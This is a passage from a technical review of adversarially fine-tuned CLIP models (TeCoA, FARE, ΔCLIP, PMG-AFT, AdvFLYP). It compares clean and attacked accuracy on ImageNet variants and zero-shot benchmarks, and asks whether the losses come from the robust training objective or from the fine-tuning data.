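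The most expensive approach is to train adversarially from the start. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, did this for a model called ΔCLIP on DataComp-1B, a web collection of about a billion captioned pictures. Write $s_{ij}=\cos(\phi(x_i+\delta_i),\psi(t_j))/T$ for the match between perturbed picture $i$ and caption $j$ in a batch, where $T$ is a learned scaling constant. The main loss is

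$$\min_{\phi}\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}-\sum_i\Big[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ki}}}\Big].$$

The first and second terms reward finding the right caption for each picture and the right picture for each caption, respectively. The attack is designed to make pictures match the wrong captions. To save computation, Wang and colleagues trained on about 5.1 billion samples at 112 by 112 pixels and on far fewer at 224 and 336. The attack budget was 4/255 in the first two stages and 8/255 in the last.

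### Clean accuracy before and after

Wang and colleagues tested all three kinds of model on unattacked pictures. The TeCoA and FARE models started from OpenAI's ViT-L/14. The last column averages their results on nine zero-shot datasets: Caltech-101, Cars, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, DTD, Aircraft, Flowers, Pets and EuroSAT (satellite pictures).

| Model | Training ε | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ObjectNet (%) | Nine datasets (%) |
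|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | None | 75.5 | 69.8 | 87.8 | 59.6 | 68.9 | 72.7 |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 80.1 | 70.5 | 80.1 | 58.4 | 47.6 | 54.8 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 74.9 | 64.1 | 74.4 | 54.2 | 39.6 | 47.8 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 74.5 | 67.3 | 85.5 | 59.7 | 53.4 | 64.1 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 70.8 | 62.2 | 80.2 | 56.7 | 43.9 | 56.6 |
| ΔCLIP | 4/255, then 8/255 | 74.8 | 66.7 | 91.3 | 68.3 | 63.3 | 73.0 |

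Adversarial training improved the accuracy of most ImageNet-only architectures on renditions, but all four fine-tuned CLIP models lost between 2.3 and 13.4 points. On sketches, the CLIP models' accuracy was at best unchanged. Of the four shifted test sets, ObjectNet had the largest losses, from 15.5 to 29.3 points.

FARE does better than TeCoA at the same budget on every shifted test set except ImageNetV2, and much better on the nine datasets. At 4/255, TeCoA lowers accuracy on Cars from 77.9% to 37.8%, while FARE lowers it to 63.8%. The drop in accuracy from FARE seems to depend heavily on the network and the training recipe, though. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) reports that FARE lowered ImageNet accuracy from 67.4% to 54.9% at a budget of only 1/255.

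Adversarial training helps with tiny images in fixed-feature transfer but not in zero-shot use. Adversarial fine-tuning at 4/255 lowers CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.6% to 78.4% with TeCoA and 76.3% with FARE. Ordinary CLIP has little room to improve on this dataset, and zero-shot use doesn't train a new classifier on the changed features.

ΔCLIP has the highest accuracy on both renditions and sketches, and it matches the ordinary ViT-L/14 on the nine datasets overall. Its one large loss among the nine is on EuroSAT, where it gets 37.8% and the ViT-L/14 gets 62.6%. But ΔCLIP is a bigger network (ViT-H/14), uses larger input images, and was trained on different data, with an equal mix of original and machine-written captions. Wang and colleagues do not compare it with the same network trained without attacks, so its relative robustness τ is unknown.

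ΔCLIP's resistance to attack carries over to renditions unusually well. Under L∞ attacks of size 4/255, it gets 60.0% on ImageNet and 81.5% on ImageNet-R, or 80% and 89% of its clean accuracy. TeCoA trained at 4/255 gets 42.5% and 41.9%, a little over half of its clean accuracy on each. These scores come from 1,000 images per dataset, so differences of two or three points mean little, but these models differ by far more.

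### The robust objective or the fine-tuning data?

Wang and colleagues suspect that TeCoA and FARE overfit to ImageNet because it lacks the variety of web data. If so, fine-tuning on ImageNet without attacks should also lower accuracy on renditions. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, list results for a version of CLIP ViT-L/14 before and after fitting a linear classifier to ordinary ImageNet photographs:

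| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.2 | 70.1 | 88.9 | 60.2 | 70.0 |
| With a linear classifier | 85.4 | 75.9 | 84.2 | 57.4 | 66.2 |

Learning ImageNet's labels thus lowers CLIP's accuracy by nearly 5 points on renditions and 3 on sketches, even without an attack. The drop on ObjectNet is only 4 points, far less than with TeCoA. This control changes only the last layer, while TeCoA changes the whole encoder. Wortsman and colleagues warn that more aggressive fine-tuning can greatly lower accuracy on shifted pictures, so a clean control that changed the whole encoder might lose more.

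Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, ran the converse experiment, keeping the attack and changing the data. Their method, AdvFLYP, fine-tunes CLIP on one million captioned web pictures with the same kind of loss as ΔCLIP, plus penalties for distorting the features and outputs. They compared it with PMG-AFT, a variant of TeCoA from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, which also penalises departures from the original model's outputs. Both started from CLIP ViT-B/32, a smaller model, with a budget of 1/255:

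| Model | Fine-tuning data | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | None | 59.8 | 65.1 | 39.5 | 33.3 |
| PMG-AFT | ImageNet with labels | 61.7 | 59.9 | 36.9 | 21.5 |
| AdvFLYP | Web pictures with captions | 52.4 | 60.4 | 37.1 | 22.4 |

Replacing ImageNet with web data raised accuracy on the three shifted test sets by less than a point each, so the losses occur even without narrow training data. A million web pictures may still be too few, since Xing and colleagues found that clean accuracy on other datasets kept rising as they added more. ΔCLIP was trained on thousands of times as many samples, so its better results may come more from the scale of adversarial training than from variety alone.

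Accuracy on ImageNet itself rose 2 points with ImageNet labels and fell 7 with web captions. Effective robustness accounts for these changes, but the baseline has to consist of ordinary image-text models, because even an ordinary CLIP lies far above the trend for models trained only on ImageNet when tested on renditions. A rough baseline is the straight line through CLIP ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 on logit-scaled axes. Two other ordinary models, the 336-pixel ViT-L/14 and OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 (trained on LAION), lie within 0.2 points of this line on renditions. On sketches, OpenCLIP lies about 4 points above it, so smaller deviations there mean little.

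| Model | What it learned from after or instead of CLIP's original training | ρ on ImageNet-R | ρ on ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, no attack | ImageNet labels | −12 | −18 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | ImageNet labels | −12 | −8 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | ImageNet labels | −13 | −5 |
| PMG-AFT, 1/255 | ImageNet labels | −9 | −5 |
| FARE, 2/255 | ImageNet pictures only | −1 | +2 |
| FARE, 4/255 | ImageNet pictures only | −2 | +4 |
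| AdvFLYP, 1/255 | Web captions | +9 | +5 |
| ΔCLIP | Web captions | +4 | +10 |

Every model trained on ImageNet labels falls well below the line, including the one trained without adversarial examples. Shi and colleagues described this effect, which occurs because training on ImageNet labels raises the score that the baseline predicts. TeCoA's negative ρ is therefore poor evidence against the robust objective.

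AdvFLYP gives a fairer test because it and the baseline models all learned from web captions. Its ρ on renditions is about 9 points, whereas robust convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet gained 15 to 22, which suggests that adversarial training still helps, but less. The estimate is uncertain because AdvFLYP is less accurate on ImageNet than both of the models that define the line. With the flatter slope of the ImageNet-only trend, its ρ would be about 5 points. Either way, the benefit is too small to offset the general loss of accuracy, and ordinary CLIP still recognises renditions better.

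On other zero-shot datasets, the robust objective does more damage than the choice of data. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 without attacks on 100,000 pictures from either source and averaged its accuracy over 14 datasets:

| Fine-tuning of CLIP ViT-B/32 | Average over 14 datasets |
|---|---|
| None | 62.0% |
| 100,000 web pictures, no attack | 62.1% |
| 100,000 ImageNet pictures, no attack | 60.5% |
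| 100,000 web pictures, AdvFLYP | 53.7% |

Switching from web pictures to ImageNet lowers accuracy by less than 2 points, while adding the attack lowers it by over 8. The clean and adversarial runs also differ in their loss and perhaps in how long they trained, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Adversarial training on much narrower data can still be harmful. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) reports results for CLIP models adversarially fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet, which has only 200 classes of small pictures. Their accuracy on the full ImageNet fell from 59.7% to between 27.8% and 48.8%.

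The text paired with training images also affects how well robustness transfers to new tasks. Xing and colleagues had another model write a caption for every ImageNet image, then used these captions in place of the class labels. Average accuracy under attack on the 14 datasets rose from 33.9% with PMG-AFT to 36.9%, close to the 37.7% AdvFLYP reached with web data. The same kind of loss with plain class labels did not help, so most of the improvement seems to come from richer descriptions rather than more varied images.

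None of these experiments compares accuracy on renditions and sketches after fine-tuning the whole CLIP encoder on ImageNet with and without attacks, under otherwise identical settings. That comparison would show directly how much of TeCoA's accuracy loss on those images comes from the attacks.
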